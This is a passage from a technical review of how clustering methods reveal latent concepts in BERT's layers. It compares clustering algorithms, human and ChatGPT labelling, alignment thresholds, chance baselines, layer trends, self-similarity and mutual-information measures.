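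The researchers therefore tried from 200 to 1,600 clusters in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 by inspection. Dalvi and colleagues also chose 1,000, to avoid having many clusters with more than 1,000 members or many with fewer than five different words. Later work has also used smaller numbers, such as 600.

Researchers choose the number of clusters, K, and nobody has shown that BERT's layers contain 1,000 natural groups or any other number. The choice matters less for comparisons between layers, provided K is the same in each. Sajjad and colleagues found much the same trends across layers when they repeated their analysis with 600 clusters. The choice matters more for a statement such as "30% of the clusters match a part of speech", because that percentage depends on K as well as on BERT.

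### Memory and the K-means alternative

Agglomerative clustering needs a lot of memory because it stores the distances between all pairs of vectors. For 200,000 vectors there are about 20 billion pairs, and Dalvi and colleagues put the memory requirement at about 400 gigabytes. Memory grows with the square of the number of vectors, so clustering all 5 million words of their sample would take 625 times as much, or about 250,000 gigabytes. Compressing each vector to fewer numbers would only slightly reduce the memory needed for the pairs, and Sajjad and colleagues avoided it because it could discard information.

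In *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024) tested K-means as a less computationally demanding replacement for clustering with Ward's criterion. K-means starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. It is designed to reduce the same total squared distance as Ward's criterion, but it can reassign vectors in every round and only has to store the vectors and the centres. Because the result depends on the starting centres, the researchers ran it ten times with different ones.

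To compare the methods, they needed vectors for which they knew roughly what good clusters would look like. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks that label every word, since fine-tuning makes the clusters match the task's labels more closely. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, semantic tagging (with labels such as "person" or "day of week") and CCG supertagging, which gives each word one of more than 1,000 grammatical categories based on what the word can combine with. They set K to 600.

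The table shows the results for layer 12. The first number in each cell is alignment, the percentage of clusters in which at least 95% of the words share a label. The second is coverage, the percentage of labels that at least one cluster matches. The subsets contained 222,000 to 245,000 words, and the full datasets 797,000 to 923,000.

| Task | Agglomerative, subset | K-means, same subset | K-means, full data |
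|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 47.8 / 60.0 | 60.2 / 60.0 | 68.3 / 75.5 |
| CCG supertags | 67.2 / 22.6 | 70.5 / 23.6 | 76.8 / 25.9 |
| Semantic tags | 46.8 / 50.7 | 58.8 / 59.7 | 68.0 / 67.2 |

K-means did at least as well as agglomerative clustering on the same words, and even better on the full datasets. It needed 13 to 16 gigabytes of memory for the full datasets, compared with 371 to 450 for agglomerative clustering of the subsets, and it took less time. K stayed at 600 as the data increased, so the average cluster grew about fourfold. The improvement from more data therefore isn't due to tiny clusters, which match a label easily.

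A compromise called the Leaders algorithm replaces nearby vectors with their average in a single pass, then applies agglomerative clustering to the averages. Its clusters aligned better with CCG supertags than those from K-means at layers 10 and 11 (79.0% versus 75.2% at layer 10), but it still needed about 400 gigabytes.

These results make K-means a reasonable default, but Hawasly and colleagues judged the clusters only by how well they match labels, which they acknowledge may miss other aspects of quality. They also clustered the same sentences they had used to fine-tune BERT, so the alignment percentages may be higher than they would be on new text.

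There is also some evidence that clusters in BERT don't have the shape that K-means assumes. Dalvi and colleagues first tried to assign new words to their existing clusters by choosing the cluster with the nearest mean. This was inaccurate, which they attribute to the clusters' irregular shapes, so they trained a classifier instead. K-means also assigns every vector to the nearest mean, so it may split an irregular group into several compact ones, each of which could still match a label well.

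The larger scale also let Hawasly and colleagues test the effect of leaving out words by frequency. For layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a text generator, they removed words that occurred fewer than five or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data. Alignment with parts of speech fell from 27.5% to 22.2%, and coverage from 55.6% to 28.9%. Some parts of speech consist of a few very common words, which may explain why so many labels disappeared. The test used a different model and frequency limits, but it suggests that a sample without common words gives an incomplete picture of a layer's grammar.

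### Human, automatic and task labels

An unlabelled cluster is just a list of words in their sentences. Dalvi and colleagues had three people label 279 of the 1,000 clusters from layer 12. The annotators saw a word cloud for each cluster and the sentences containing its words, and judged whether the cluster was meaningful. If it was, they gave it one or more hierarchical labels, such as "semantic: entertainment: sport: ice hockey". They also judged whether the cluster would form a meaningful group with its sibling, the cluster next to it in the tree of mergers. For example, a cluster of American rock bands and a cluster of British ones together form a group of rock bands.

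The main advantage of using human annotators is that they can recognise groups that no existing tag set contains. But their labels partly reflect their instructions, which were to name a cluster by its meaning first, by syntax second and by other features after that. Because of this, the 152 semantic labels out of 174 are weak evidence that meaning dominates layer 12.

Agreement was fairly good. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61 for whether a cluster was meaningful and 0.64 for whether it combined well with its sibling. These figures compare each annotator's answers with consolidated answers that the annotators helped determine, so they probably overstate how much the annotators agreed with one another. It would also help to know how often people find a meaning in groups of words picked at random, but the study describes no such control.

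Human labelling is too slow for thirteen layers, so comparisons across layers mostly rely on automatic tags. A program can find shared prefixes, suffixes and capital letters from the spelling alone. For dictionary meanings, researchers look words up in WordNet, a database that sorts words into broad categories such as "food" and "person", or in LIWC, a word list that psychologists use. A word's part of speech, semantic tag and syntactic category depend on the sentence it appears in. Sajjad and colleagues trained taggers to assign these, with 94.9% to 96.9% accuracy on standard datasets.

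The taggers are fine-tuned copies of BERT. If BERT places an unusual verb among the nouns, the tagger may well label it a noun too, and the cluster will look purer than it is. The taggers' high accuracy should keep this effect small on average, but it could matter for rare constructions and for clusters close to the threshold.

More recently, researchers have used language models for some of the labelling. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) cluster the tokens of programs, label their syntax with tools that analyse code without running it, and prompt large language models for further labels. Language models can label far more clusters than people can, and their labels aren't limited to a fixed set of tags. A control with random groups is still needed, because a language model may name a group even when its members have no real relation.

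Task labels are the easiest to obtain because they come with the dataset. In sentiment classification, each word takes the label of its sentence, as "film" did in the example above.

### The alignment formula

With automatic tags and task labels, a rule has to decide when a cluster as a whole receives a label. For a cluster C and a label z, the usual rule is

(number of members of C with label z) / (number of members of C) ≥ θ

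Dalvi and colleagues and ConceptX both use an alignment threshold θ of 90%, while Hawasly and colleagues use 95%. A cluster of 200 words with 184 adjectives is 92% adjectives, so it is labelled an adjective cluster at the 90% threshold but receives no label at 95%. A cluster can also receive several labels, such as "proper noun" and "capitalised".

The formula printed in the ConceptX paper divides the overlap by the number of words that have the label, whereas the usual rule divides it by the size of the cluster. If the sample contains 60,000 nouns, and 190 of the 200 words in a cluster are nouns, the usual rule gives 190/200 = 95%, while the printed formula gives 190/60,000, or about 0.3%.

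The printed version is almost certainly a mistake. It would require a noun cluster to contain 90% of all the nouns in the sample, so hardly more than one cluster could match each label. Yet Sajjad and colleagues report that 13% of BERT's clusters, about 130 per layer, match one of 48 part-of-speech tags. They also say that a cluster of "good" and "great" matches "adjective" because more than 90% of its words are adjectives, which is the usual rule.

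A cluster's label can also depend on whether a study counts occurrences or unique words. In a cluster of 100 occurrences, for example, ten nouns might appear nine times each and ten verbs once each. Nouns would then make up 90% of the occurrences but half of the unique words. Dalvi and colleagues count occurrences, whereas the ConceptX formula uses sets of unique words, so the same cluster could count as a noun cluster in one study but not in the other.

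Alignment alone can be misleading if all the matches involve one label. If 40% of a layer's clusters were noun clusters and no other part of speech had a cluster, the layer would score 40%, the same as a layer whose matching 40% covered every part of speech. Hawasly and colleagues therefore also report coverage and average the two. For K-means on the full part-of-speech data, the combined score is (68.3 + 75.5)/2, or about 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

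Alignment also depends on how broad the labels are. When Sajjad and colleagues merged part-of-speech tags into broader ones, such as a single tag for all verb forms, the share of BERT's clusters that matched a tag rose from 13% to 42%. They infer that models learn a coarser hierarchy than the tags express. That is plausible, but merging labels can never lower the score, because a cluster of past-tense verbs is also a cluster of verbs.

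### Matches that occur by chance

Some clusters will pass the threshold by luck, especially if they are small or the label is common. If a share p of all tokens has a label, the probability that at least nine of ten independent tokens have it is 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰. This is 1.1% when p is 50%, but 37.6% when p is 80%. A dataset in which four out of five reviews are positive would therefore produce many "positive" ten-token clusters even if the clusters had nothing to do with sentiment.

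The table gives this probability for several kinds of cluster. Its last row assumes that every token takes the label of its sentence.

| Cluster and requirement | Label covers 50% of tokens | Label covers 80% of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 independent tokens, at least 9 with the label | 1.1% | 37.6% |
| 10 independent tokens, all 10 with the label | 0.1% | 10.7% |
| 100 independent tokens, at least 90 with the label | below 0.1% | 0.6% |
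| 100 tokens, 20 from each of 5 sentences, at least 90 with the label | 3.1% | 32.8% |

A large cluster is unlikely to pass by chance if its members are independent. Tokens that take their label from the same sentence are not independent. The 100 tokens in the last row come from only five sentences, so they amount to five separate pieces of evidence, and the cluster passes whenever all five sentences happen to have the label.

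Repeated words cause a similar problem with linguistic tags. Ten occurrences of "Paris" are nearly always all proper nouns, so they show little more than one would. The limit of ten occurrences per word helps, as does Hawasly and colleagues' rule that a cluster must contain more than five different words to count as aligned.

Dependence within sentences is probably minor in Dalvi and colleagues' news sample, because they kept fewer words than they had sentences. It is a greater risk in a fine-tuned sentiment model. If fine-tuning moves all the words of a sentence closer together, a late-layer cluster may contain many tokens from few sentences. The number of class-aligned clusters could then rise partly because the clusters have become collections of sentences.

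To estimate how many clusters would pass the threshold by chance, a researcher can keep the clusters fixed, shuffle the labels among the sentences many times, and count the passing clusters after each shuffle. This leaves the dependence within sentences intact. For linguistic tags, the researcher can shuffle the tags among the words of the vocabulary, much as Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do for probes.

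The pre-trained model can also serve as a comparison, because it can process the same sentences with the same labels and the same K. Durrani and colleagues found that it has only neutral clusters on the sentiment task, so the mix of labels alone is unlikely to produce class-aligned clusters. But the pre-trained model may scatter the words of a sentence more widely than the fine-tuned model does. Its chance rate would then be lower, and only the shuffled labels would give the right baseline for the fine-tuned layers.

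## What the clusters contain, layer by layer, in pre-trained BERT

Dalvi and colleagues randomly picked 279 of the 1,000 clusters from layer 12, the last layer of pre-trained BERT, and their annotators judged 243 of them (87.1%) meaningful. The share for all 1,000 clusters is probably within four points of that. But the annotators saw only layer 12, so we don't know how many clusters in earlier layers they would have found meaningful. The counts that compare layers all rely on automatic tags.

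### What people found at layer 12

For each cluster, the annotators could answer yes, no, or that they couldn't judge. They also judged that 142 of 187 pairs of sibling clusters (75.9%) would form a meaningful group if combined.

The kappa scores for these two questions, 0.61 and 0.64, are lower than the raw agreement, 92% and 82%, because much of the raw agreement could arise by chance. Two people who each answered yes at random 87% of the time would still agree on about 77% of clusters (0.87² + 0.13²).

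The number of annotators is less clear. Dalvi and colleagues report three, but Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) mention six linguists in *ConceptX*, which describes the annotation software. Perhaps the six divided up the clusters so that three people looked at each one.

The annotators produced 174 labels, of which 152 were semantic, 11 lexical, 10 morphological (about word form and part of speech) and one syntactic (for words at the start of a sentence). Many of the semantic labels are much finer than those of standard tag sets. For example, two sibling clusters both contain decimal numbers, but one has percentages, as in "9.6%", and the other has sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". A part-of-speech tagger would label all of them "cardinal number". The numbers themselves can be identical, so only context can separate them.

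Other clusters contain places in Germany, football players, wine terms, or references to the 18th and 19th centuries. Some labels are approximate. The examples under "land animal" include ants, cobras and leopards, but also bees, "Paw" and "Sumatran".

Some clusters reflect associations in BERT's training text. One combines "Moms", "Granny" and "Aunt" with "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny", although the sentences around the job titles don't give anyone's sex. Dalvi and colleagues see a risk that such associations could lead to unfair predictions, for instance if a loan application were judged partly by the background that a name suggests. The clusters show that BERT represents these words similarly, but not that a model trained for such a task would use the similarity.

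The human labels aren't fully independent of the automatic ones. Alam and colleagues' software shows annotators automatic tags to save them work, and a few of the final labels contain WordNet or LIWC tags.

### BERT ConceptNet

Dalvi and colleagues then used the labelled clusters to build a larger dataset, BERT ConceptNet. They trained a logistic regression classifier to predict which cluster a word's vector belongs to, and ran it on 2 million more news sentences. They kept a word only if the classifier gave its cluster a probability of at least 0.97. The dataset has 997,195 labelled words in context, an average of 5,731 per label, but the counts are very uneven. One cluster of adverbs ending in "-ly" gained 75,166 words, while a cluster of fictional people gained 114.

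The classifier's precision on held-out examples was 75% before the researchers added the probability threshold, which should have raised it. This precision measures how often the classifier picks the right cluster, but a person may not agree that every member of the cluster fits its label. BERT ConceptNet is therefore more useful for studying BERT's own groupings than as a general dictionary of word categories.

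The researchers looked for the smallest set of neurons (single numbers in BERT's vectors) that could identify a category. They needed 74 neurons for the standard tag "person" but only 19 for the narrower category of Muslim names.

### Language models as annotators

People labelled 279 clusters, but dividing each of the thirteen layers into 1,000 clusters would give 13,000. In *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023) tested whether ChatGPT could label clusters instead. They gave it the words in a cluster, without the sentences, and asked for a short label. Three people then judged the labels for the clusters in BERT ConceptNet.

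The judges reached a majority verdict on 269 labels and found 244 (90.7%) acceptable. Of the acceptable labels, they called 181 accurate and 60 imprecise, so about two thirds of all the labels were accurate. Agreement on accuracy was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34. The judges preferred ChatGPT's label for 82 clusters and the human label for 58, and considered the two equal for 121.

ChatGPT was weakest on clusters whose words share a form or a grammatical role. It labelled a group of third-person singular verbs "Actions/Events in News Articles". It also made errors because it lacked context, such as labelling a cluster of cricket scores "Numerical Data". Adding ten sentences to the prompt corrected that label and improved 11 of the 40 poor labels the researchers tried it on. In ten other cases, a content filter blocked the request, including one about a cluster on crime and assault.

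These errors would matter in a comparison of layers. The table shows how Mousi and colleagues classified the two sets of labels, as percentages of clusters.

| Type of label | People | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 68.4 | 85.5 |
| Lexical | 16.7 | 1.1 |
| Morphological | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Syntactic | 2.2 | none |
| Uninterpretable | 9.7 | 3.3 |

If ChatGPT labelled layer 0 in the same way, it would probably give semantic labels to many groups that share only a few letters, and the difference between early and late layers would shrink. When Mousi and colleagues instead asked for a letter sequence that the words had in common, ChatGPT correctly labelled all the lexical clusters it had previously got wrong. But researchers have to suspect that a cluster is lexical before choosing that prompt.

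ChatGPT labelled 21 of the 26 clusters that human annotators had found uninterpretable, which the researchers count as a success. It may have recognised something the annotators missed, but the test had no random word groups as a control.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar imbalance with a newer model, GPT-4o, in their study of programming-language models. A single expert preferred GPT-4o's semantic labels to human ones in 83.2% of cases, but its syntactic labels in only 38.4%. When the prompt included examples and context, the same expert judged 95.8% of its labels acceptable.

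Mousi and colleagues released 39,000 labelled clusters, which matches five models with thirteen layers each and 600 clusters per layer. They also trained probes to recognise members of individual clusters, and their listed examples reached accuracies of 94% to 100%. This is weak evidence that the labels describe real categories, because the clusters were built from vectors that were already close together. Selectivity was also low. For "Names of people and places in the Middle East", accuracy was 97% and selectivity was 6 percentage points, so a probe could learn arbitrary labels with 91% accuracy.

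### How the groups change with depth

To compare layers, Dalvi and colleagues counted how many clusters in each layer matched each kind of automatic label. The table shows their counts for layer 12 and the trend across layers. CCG categories describe what a word can combine with grammatically, and phrase tags mark positions such as the beginning of a noun phrase.

| Automatic label | Clusters at layer 12 (of 1,000) | Trend from layer 0 to layer 12 |
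|---|---|---|
| Shared letter sequence | 20 | Highest at layer 0, then falls steadily |
| Suffix | 5 | Peaks in the lower-middle layers |
| Capitalisation | 229 | Lowest in the lower layers, then rises |
| Part of speech | 297 | Low at first, high in the middle and upper layers |
| Semantic tag | 96 | Low at first, high in the middle and upper layers |
| CCG category | 87 | Low at first, high in the middle and upper layers |
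| Phrase tag | 63 | Low at first, high in the middle and upper layers |
| WordNet category | 39 | High at layer 0, falls after the middle layers |
| LIWC category | 15 | High at layer 0, falls after the middle layers |
| First word in the sentence | 35 | None at layer 0, mostly in the last layers |

A cluster can match several labels, so the counts overlap. The researchers scaled each label's counts by that label's own maximum, so the trends don't show whether one label is more common than another at a given layer.

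The letter-sequence groups in the lowest layers come from BERT's subwords, and the shared letters often mean nothing, as with "ome". Suffixes have grammatical functions, since "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective and "-ed" usually marks the past tense. This may be why suffix groups still appear in the middle layers, where grammar has more influence on the clusters.

Capitalisation seems to be an exception among spelling properties, because it becomes more prominent with depth. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters that match it consist of named entities, such as people, places and organisations. BERT most likely groups these words because they are names, which have capital letters in English. Counting capitalisation as a lexical label would therefore overstate how much the upper layers group words by spelling.

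The results for sentence position show that a layer can encode information that its clusters don't reflect. Layer 0 adds a vector for each token's position, which makes the first word easy to identify, but no cluster there consists mainly of first words. This is presumably because differences between words affect the distances much more than differences in position. By the last layers, position has enough weight that 35 clusters align with it.

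Parts of speech show the same contrast. Probes on layer 0 already predict them with 89% accuracy, but few clusters in the lower layers match a part of speech.

The rise of phrase tags is harder to reconcile with Jawahar and colleagues' finding that clusters of short phrases matched phrase types best at layer 1. Most of the difference is probably due to what each study clustered, although nobody has tested both methods on the same data. Jawahar and colleagues clustered whole phrases, which need little context, while Dalvi and colleagues clustered single words, whose place in a phrase has to come from context.

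### BERT compared with other models

Sajjad and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven twelve-layer models. The table gives the share of clusters that match at least one automatic label, averaged over the layers. For the last column, the researchers merged the part-of-speech and semantic tags into broader ones.

| Model | At least one label (%) | With broader tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6 | 55.3 |
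| BERT, cased | 47.2 | 61.5 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 62.9 |
| BERT, uncased | 50.4 | 63.6 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 64.0 |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0 | 77.7 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4 | 81.0 |

In this analysis, only 13% of the clusters in the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capital letters, match a part of speech. Dalvi and colleagues studied the same version earlier and found 30% at layer 12. The 13% is an average that includes the bottom layers, and it comes from a sample of more frequent words.

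XLNet has the lowest share in the table but outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, so a higher total doesn't make a model better. Grammar only partly explains the high totals of the two multilingual models. Their vocabularies have to serve many languages and contain many short pieces, so these models split English words more often. Suffix groups make up 25% of XLM-RoBERTa's clusters but only 1% of cased BERT's.

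The multilingual models also have more grammatical clusters, and about a quarter of their clusters match a part of speech. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that a model learns more about language when its training is harder, as it is for a multilingual model, which has to handle many grammars, and for uncased BERT, which can't rely on capital letters. Uncased BERT's clusters match parts of speech slightly more often than cased BERT's, at 16% against 13%. But the seven models also differ in training text, vocabulary and training objective, and the researchers call for more controlled experiments.

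The trends across layers are more consistent between models than the totals are. In nearly all the models, groups based on letter sequences, suffixes, WordNet and LIWC are strongest in the early layers, while grammatical groups are strongest around layers 8 to 10. This fits the probing evidence for syntax in the middle layers, though the peak comes slightly later.

The models differ most in their last layers. The number of grammatical clusters drops sharply there in XLNet and multilingual BERT, but BERT keeps many of them. If the drop occurs because the last layers specialise in the training objective, then either BERT's last layer specialises less or its predictions depend more on grammar. The cluster counts are not enough to tell which.

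ALBERT doesn't follow these layer trends. Its counts vary much less from one layer to the next, and its last layers still contain clusters of every kind. ALBERT uses a single set of weights for all its layers, while the other models have separate weights for each. Layers that all apply the same operation can specialise less. The progression in BERT therefore depends at least partly on each layer learning its own weights, not just on stacking twelve transformer layers.

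### Dictionary meaning and meaning in context

Clusters that match categories in WordNet and LIWC, which group words by meaning, are most common in the lowest layers. In layers 1 to 3, Dalvi and colleagues found groups of words about family relations, directions in space, emotion and work. They nevertheless conclude that the higher layers learn semantic relations.

Distinguishing the meaning of a word from the meaning of one occurrence resolves most of the conflict. As Sajjad and colleagues point out, WordNet and LIWC labels don't depend on the sentence, and apart from position, neither do the vectors at layer 0. Up to ten occurrences of the same word have nearly the same vector at that layer, so a cluster is in effect a list of similar words, which a dictionary matches well.

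In an invented example, a lookup gives every word one category and labels "pitcher" as a container. The word occurs ten times, always in baseball reports. At layer 0, all ten occurrences are close to "jug" and "bowl", and the cluster matches "container". In a later layer, they move to a cluster with 50 occurrences of words for other players. The new cluster fits the sentences better, but only 50 of its 60 members (83%) have the label "person", so it misses the 90% threshold and counts as unmatched.

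Clusters that match semantic tags show the opposite trend, becoming more common in the middle and upper layers. The tagger uses the whole sentence to assign tags such as "person", "role" and "geographical location". The trend is therefore evidence of contextual meaning in the upper layers, and it doesn't depend on the annotators' preference for semantic labels.

The groups that people found at layer 12 may also explain some of the fall in WordNet matches. Their labels include "baby related", "death related" and "mining and energy". Such groups can combine people, objects and actions, which WordNet puts in separate categories. Names add to the problem, because many people and companies are missing from a dictionary.

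The upper layers have fewer dictionary-like clusters, but they still contain information about what a word can mean, as Zhao and colleagues showed with averaged vectors. In these layers, a word's use in the particular sentence has more influence on which other words are nearby.

"Higher layers learn semantic relations" is a fair description if it refers to meaning in context, but it doesn't mean that the lower layers lack semantic groups. People labelled clusters only from layer 12, so no human judgement directly supports the claim that semantic groups become more common with depth.

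### Clusters that match no label

About half of cased BERT's clusters match none of the automatic labels, but the annotators could make sense of most of layer 12's clusters. Although the two figures come from different samples and aren't strictly comparable, they suggest that many unmatched clusters have an understandable basis that the tag sets don't cover.

Dalvi and colleagues describe three kinds of cluster. In some, the words fall under several narrow tags, such as different verb forms, or singular and plural nouns for food and plants. In others, the words share an obvious property that no tag covers, such as being compound words. In the rest, the researchers could not identify a connection between the words.

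Narrow tags account for much of the gap. At layer 12, replacing the original tags with nine broad ones raises the share of clusters that match a part of speech from 30% to 50%.

Other clusters combine meaning and grammar. Sajjad and colleagues show one in which names of countries appear with the related adjectives, as "France" and "French" might. The words are clearly related, but neither "place" nor "adjective" describes them all. Another cluster contains verbs about thinking in several forms. The tag "verb" would fit it but wouldn't distinguish it from other verb clusters.

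To measure this, the researchers counted how many part-of-speech tags it takes to cover 90% of a cluster. In cased BERT, one tag is enough for 13% of clusters, 11% need two and 14% need three, for a total of 38%. The total exceeds half only in multilingual BERT (60%) and XLM-RoBERTa (65%), so the researchers' claim that a combination of three labels can explain a majority of clusters holds only for those two models. Clusters are also more likely to match a combination of tags by chance than a single tag. Singular nouns, plural nouns and proper nouns together cover much of any news text, so a cluster can reach 90% without being a coherent group.

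The annotators didn't find the remaining 36 clusters meaningful. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned relations between words that people can't recognise. These clusters could equally be a by-product of the method, because Ward's method assigns every vector to a cluster and will group leftover vectors from sparse regions together. Clustering the same layer again with another sample or another value of K would help to distinguish these explanations, since a real relation should reappear.

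### Newer evidence from other clustering methods

*TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) seems to confirm the progression from word form to meaning with a different method, but it studied a fine-tuned BERT-base rather than the pre-trained model. It compared layers 3, 7 and 12 after six rounds of fine-tuning on a task that assigns words in context one of 57 roles, such as "location" or "time". The dataset has 4,872 of these words, most of them prepositions.

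Their method, called mapper, builds a graph from a layer's vectors. It sorts the vectors by length into 50 overlapping intervals, then clusters those in each interval. Each cluster becomes a node. It links two nodes if they share a vector, which can happen because the intervals overlap. A set of linked nodes is called a component. Components can be long or branching, so the method isn't limited to the compact clusters that K-means tends to produce.

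At layer 3, each component contained occurrences of a single word, largely regardless of role. At layer 7, most components belonged mainly to one role, but many roles were spread over several components. By layer 12, these components had largely merged into one group per role.

The result for layer 3 agrees with the cluster counts for pre-trained BERT and extends them to prepositions, which Dalvi and colleagues had excluded. The result for layer 12 is weaker evidence about pre-training, because the model had been fine-tuned to predict those roles. Yan and colleagues also compared the last layer after two and six rounds of fine-tuning. After two rounds, many components still mixed several roles. One contained two uses of "like" ("it seems like" and "I felt like"), which had separated by the sixth round. So at least part of the grouping by role at layer 12 comes from fine-tuning. The study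 doesn't include the pre-trained model, so we can't tell how much of this grouping existed before fine-tuning.

Yan and colleagues also found their examples by inspecting the graphs and didn't report how many components in each layer follow word form or role. Their account of layer 7 is therefore best treated as a description of one fine-tuned model.

Sharma and colleagues clustered about 310,000 tokens from three pre-trained programming-language models, CodeBERT, UniXCoder and DeepSeekCoder, using K-means with 350 clusters per layer. Lexical groups were most common in the lower layers, as in BERT. But syntactic groups peaked earlier than in BERT, in the early and middle layers, and then levelled off or declined.

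The likely reason is that the syntax of code depends less on context. The word "public" in a Java program is nearly always an access modifier, whereas an English word like "flat" can be an adjective, an adverb or a noun. At layer 12 of pre-trained CodeBERT, 328 of the 350 clusters (94%) matched a syntactic label at the 90% threshold, compared with the 30% of BERT's clusters that matched a part of speech. But the CodeBERT clusters covered only half of the available labels, which means many of them shared the same few categories.

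Lexical groups also persisted into later layers in CodeBERT than in BERT. At layer 12, about 33% of CodeBERT's clusters shared a prefix and 31% shared a suffix, while only 0.5% of BERT's clusters shared a suffix. The code study's looser threshold of 80% accounts for some of the difference. Programmers' naming habits probably account for more, since variables such as "tab1", "sum1" and "ans1" have similar forms and often similar roles.

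Sharma and colleagues tested how far the clusters depended on such names by renaming the variables without changing what the programs did. They compared cluster membership before and after using the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared members by the number of distinct members across both clusters. The average was about 0.67, where 1 would mean no change. Reordering statements disrupted the clusters more, lowering the similarity to as little as 0.53. Names therefore influence the clusters somewhat, but most of the grouping survives renaming. A similar test could show whether BERT's suffix clusters depend on the letters themselves or on the grammar that usually comes with them.

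## What distances and information measures show without cluster labels

The number of clusters that match a label depends on K, on the labels available and on the threshold. Several studies avoid these choices by measuring how close the vectors of a word's occurrences are to each other, how easily one can identify the input word from its vector, and how many directions the vectors spread over.

### Self-similarity and the narrow cone

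Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured how much a word's vector changes from one sentence to another in BERT-base and two other models. The comparison uses cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A word's self-similarity in a layer is the average over all pairs of its n occurrences:

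SelfSim(w) = 1/(n² − n) × Σ cos(vⱼ, vₖ), summed over all j ≠ k

Here vⱼ is the layer's vector for occurrence j. If a word occurs three times, with the vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the pairwise cosines are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.96, and their mean, the self-similarity, is 0.79. It would be 1 if the layer's vectors did not depend on context or position.

A cosine of 0.79 is hard to interpret on its own, because two unrelated words may also have a high cosine. If a layer's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, randomly chosen words would have an average cosine of about 0. When the average is clearly higher, the vectors lie in a narrow cone, which is called anisotropy. Ethayarajh found anisotropy in every layer of BERT. It generally increases with depth, although layer 11 is much more anisotropic than layer 12.

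Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average cosine similarity between random words in the same layer. If that average is 0.40, the word in the example has an adjusted self-similarity of 0.39. In BERT, adjusted self-similarity falls on average from lower to higher layers. This agrees with the cluster profiles, which shift from groups based on the word itself to groups based on its use.

However, the subtraction may exaggerate the fall. Suppose all vectors have length 1, occurrences of the same word have a cosine of 0.8, and different words have a cosine of 0. Adding one shared vector to everything in the layer, perpendicular to the rest and with a squared length of 3, changes the cosines to 0.95 and 0.75. The adjusted self-similarity then drops from 0.8 to 0.2, although no word has moved relative to any other and the distances that clustering uses stay the same. Dividing the difference by 1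 − 0.75 would restore the 0.8. Since BERT's anisotropy tends to increase with depth, the direction of Ethayarajh's trend is more reliable than its size.

Words such as "the", "of" and "to" have some of the lowest self-similarities, although they have few dictionary senses. Ethayarajh concludes that the variety of a word's contexts affects how much its vectors vary more than its number of meanings does, and that BERT doesn't simply choose from a fixed list of sense vectors. Dalvi and colleagues excluded these words from their clusters, so the cluster profiles leave out some of the words whose vectors change most with context.

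Ethayarajh also compared each word's vector with the average vector of its sentence. In BERT this similarity mostly decreases across the upper layers, with an exception at layer 12, so the upper layers don't just give every word in a sentence the same overall meaning. Ethayarajh adds that words from one sentence remain more similar than random words. This claim is less certain, because each word contributes to the average it is compared with, which makes even unrelated vectors look similar to their average. For example, ten perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their average.

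The study's abstract also states that a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variance in that word's representations in every layer. This can't be right for layer 0 of BERT, where a word's vectors differ only by position and sentence marker. The figure probably describes how the vectors vary around the word's average, which is a good fixed vector. It is therefore not evidence that BERT's upper layers have lost information about the word's identity.

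A more useful result comes from reducing each word's vectors in a layer to their first principal component and scoring that one fixed vector on nine standard tests of word meaning. The table shows four of the tests, and higher scores are better. GloVe and fastText are older systems with one vector per word.

| Source of the fixed vectors | Similarity (SimLex999) | Similarity (WS353) | Analogies (Google) | Categories (AP) |
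|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.194 | 0.339 | 0.189 | 0.308 |
| fastText | 0.239 | 0.432 | 0.203 | 0.291 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.315 | 0.394 | 0.236 | 0.321 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.320 | 0.383 | 0.230 | 0.321 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.221 | 0.319 | 0.175 | 0.289 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.233 | 0.325 | 0.184 | 0.294 |

Layer 1 does better than layer 12 on all nine tests, which is consistent with the fall in clusters that match WordNet. Zhao and colleagues found that averaged vectors from layer 11 did better than BERT's input vectors, but they used a probe that could pick out the useful directions, whereas the nine tests here compare the vectors as they are.

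Layer 12 does slightly better than layer 11 on seven of the nine tests. The differences are small, but BERT's training gives a reason to expect them.

### Losing and recovering the input word

Because BERT's last layer has to predict words, occurrences of the same word might come together again near the top.

In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) tested this by training three small models with six layers and 512-dimensional vectors. One was trained to translate, one to predict the next word, and one to predict hidden words, as BERT does. All three had the same data, architecture and initial parameters, so any consistent difference between them should come from the training objective.

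They estimated how much a token's vector reveals about the input word, using mutual information:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

H(X) is the uncertainty about the word X, in bits, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation Z is known. Estimating H(X | Z) directly for long vectors is very hard. The researchers instead took 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent subwords, sorted each layer's vectors into 10,000 clusters with K-means, and used each vector's cluster number as Z, so the clusters need no names. For example, if two words are equally common, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If every cluster is a 90/10 mixture of the two, about 0.47 bits remain, and the mutual information is the difference, about 0.53 bits.

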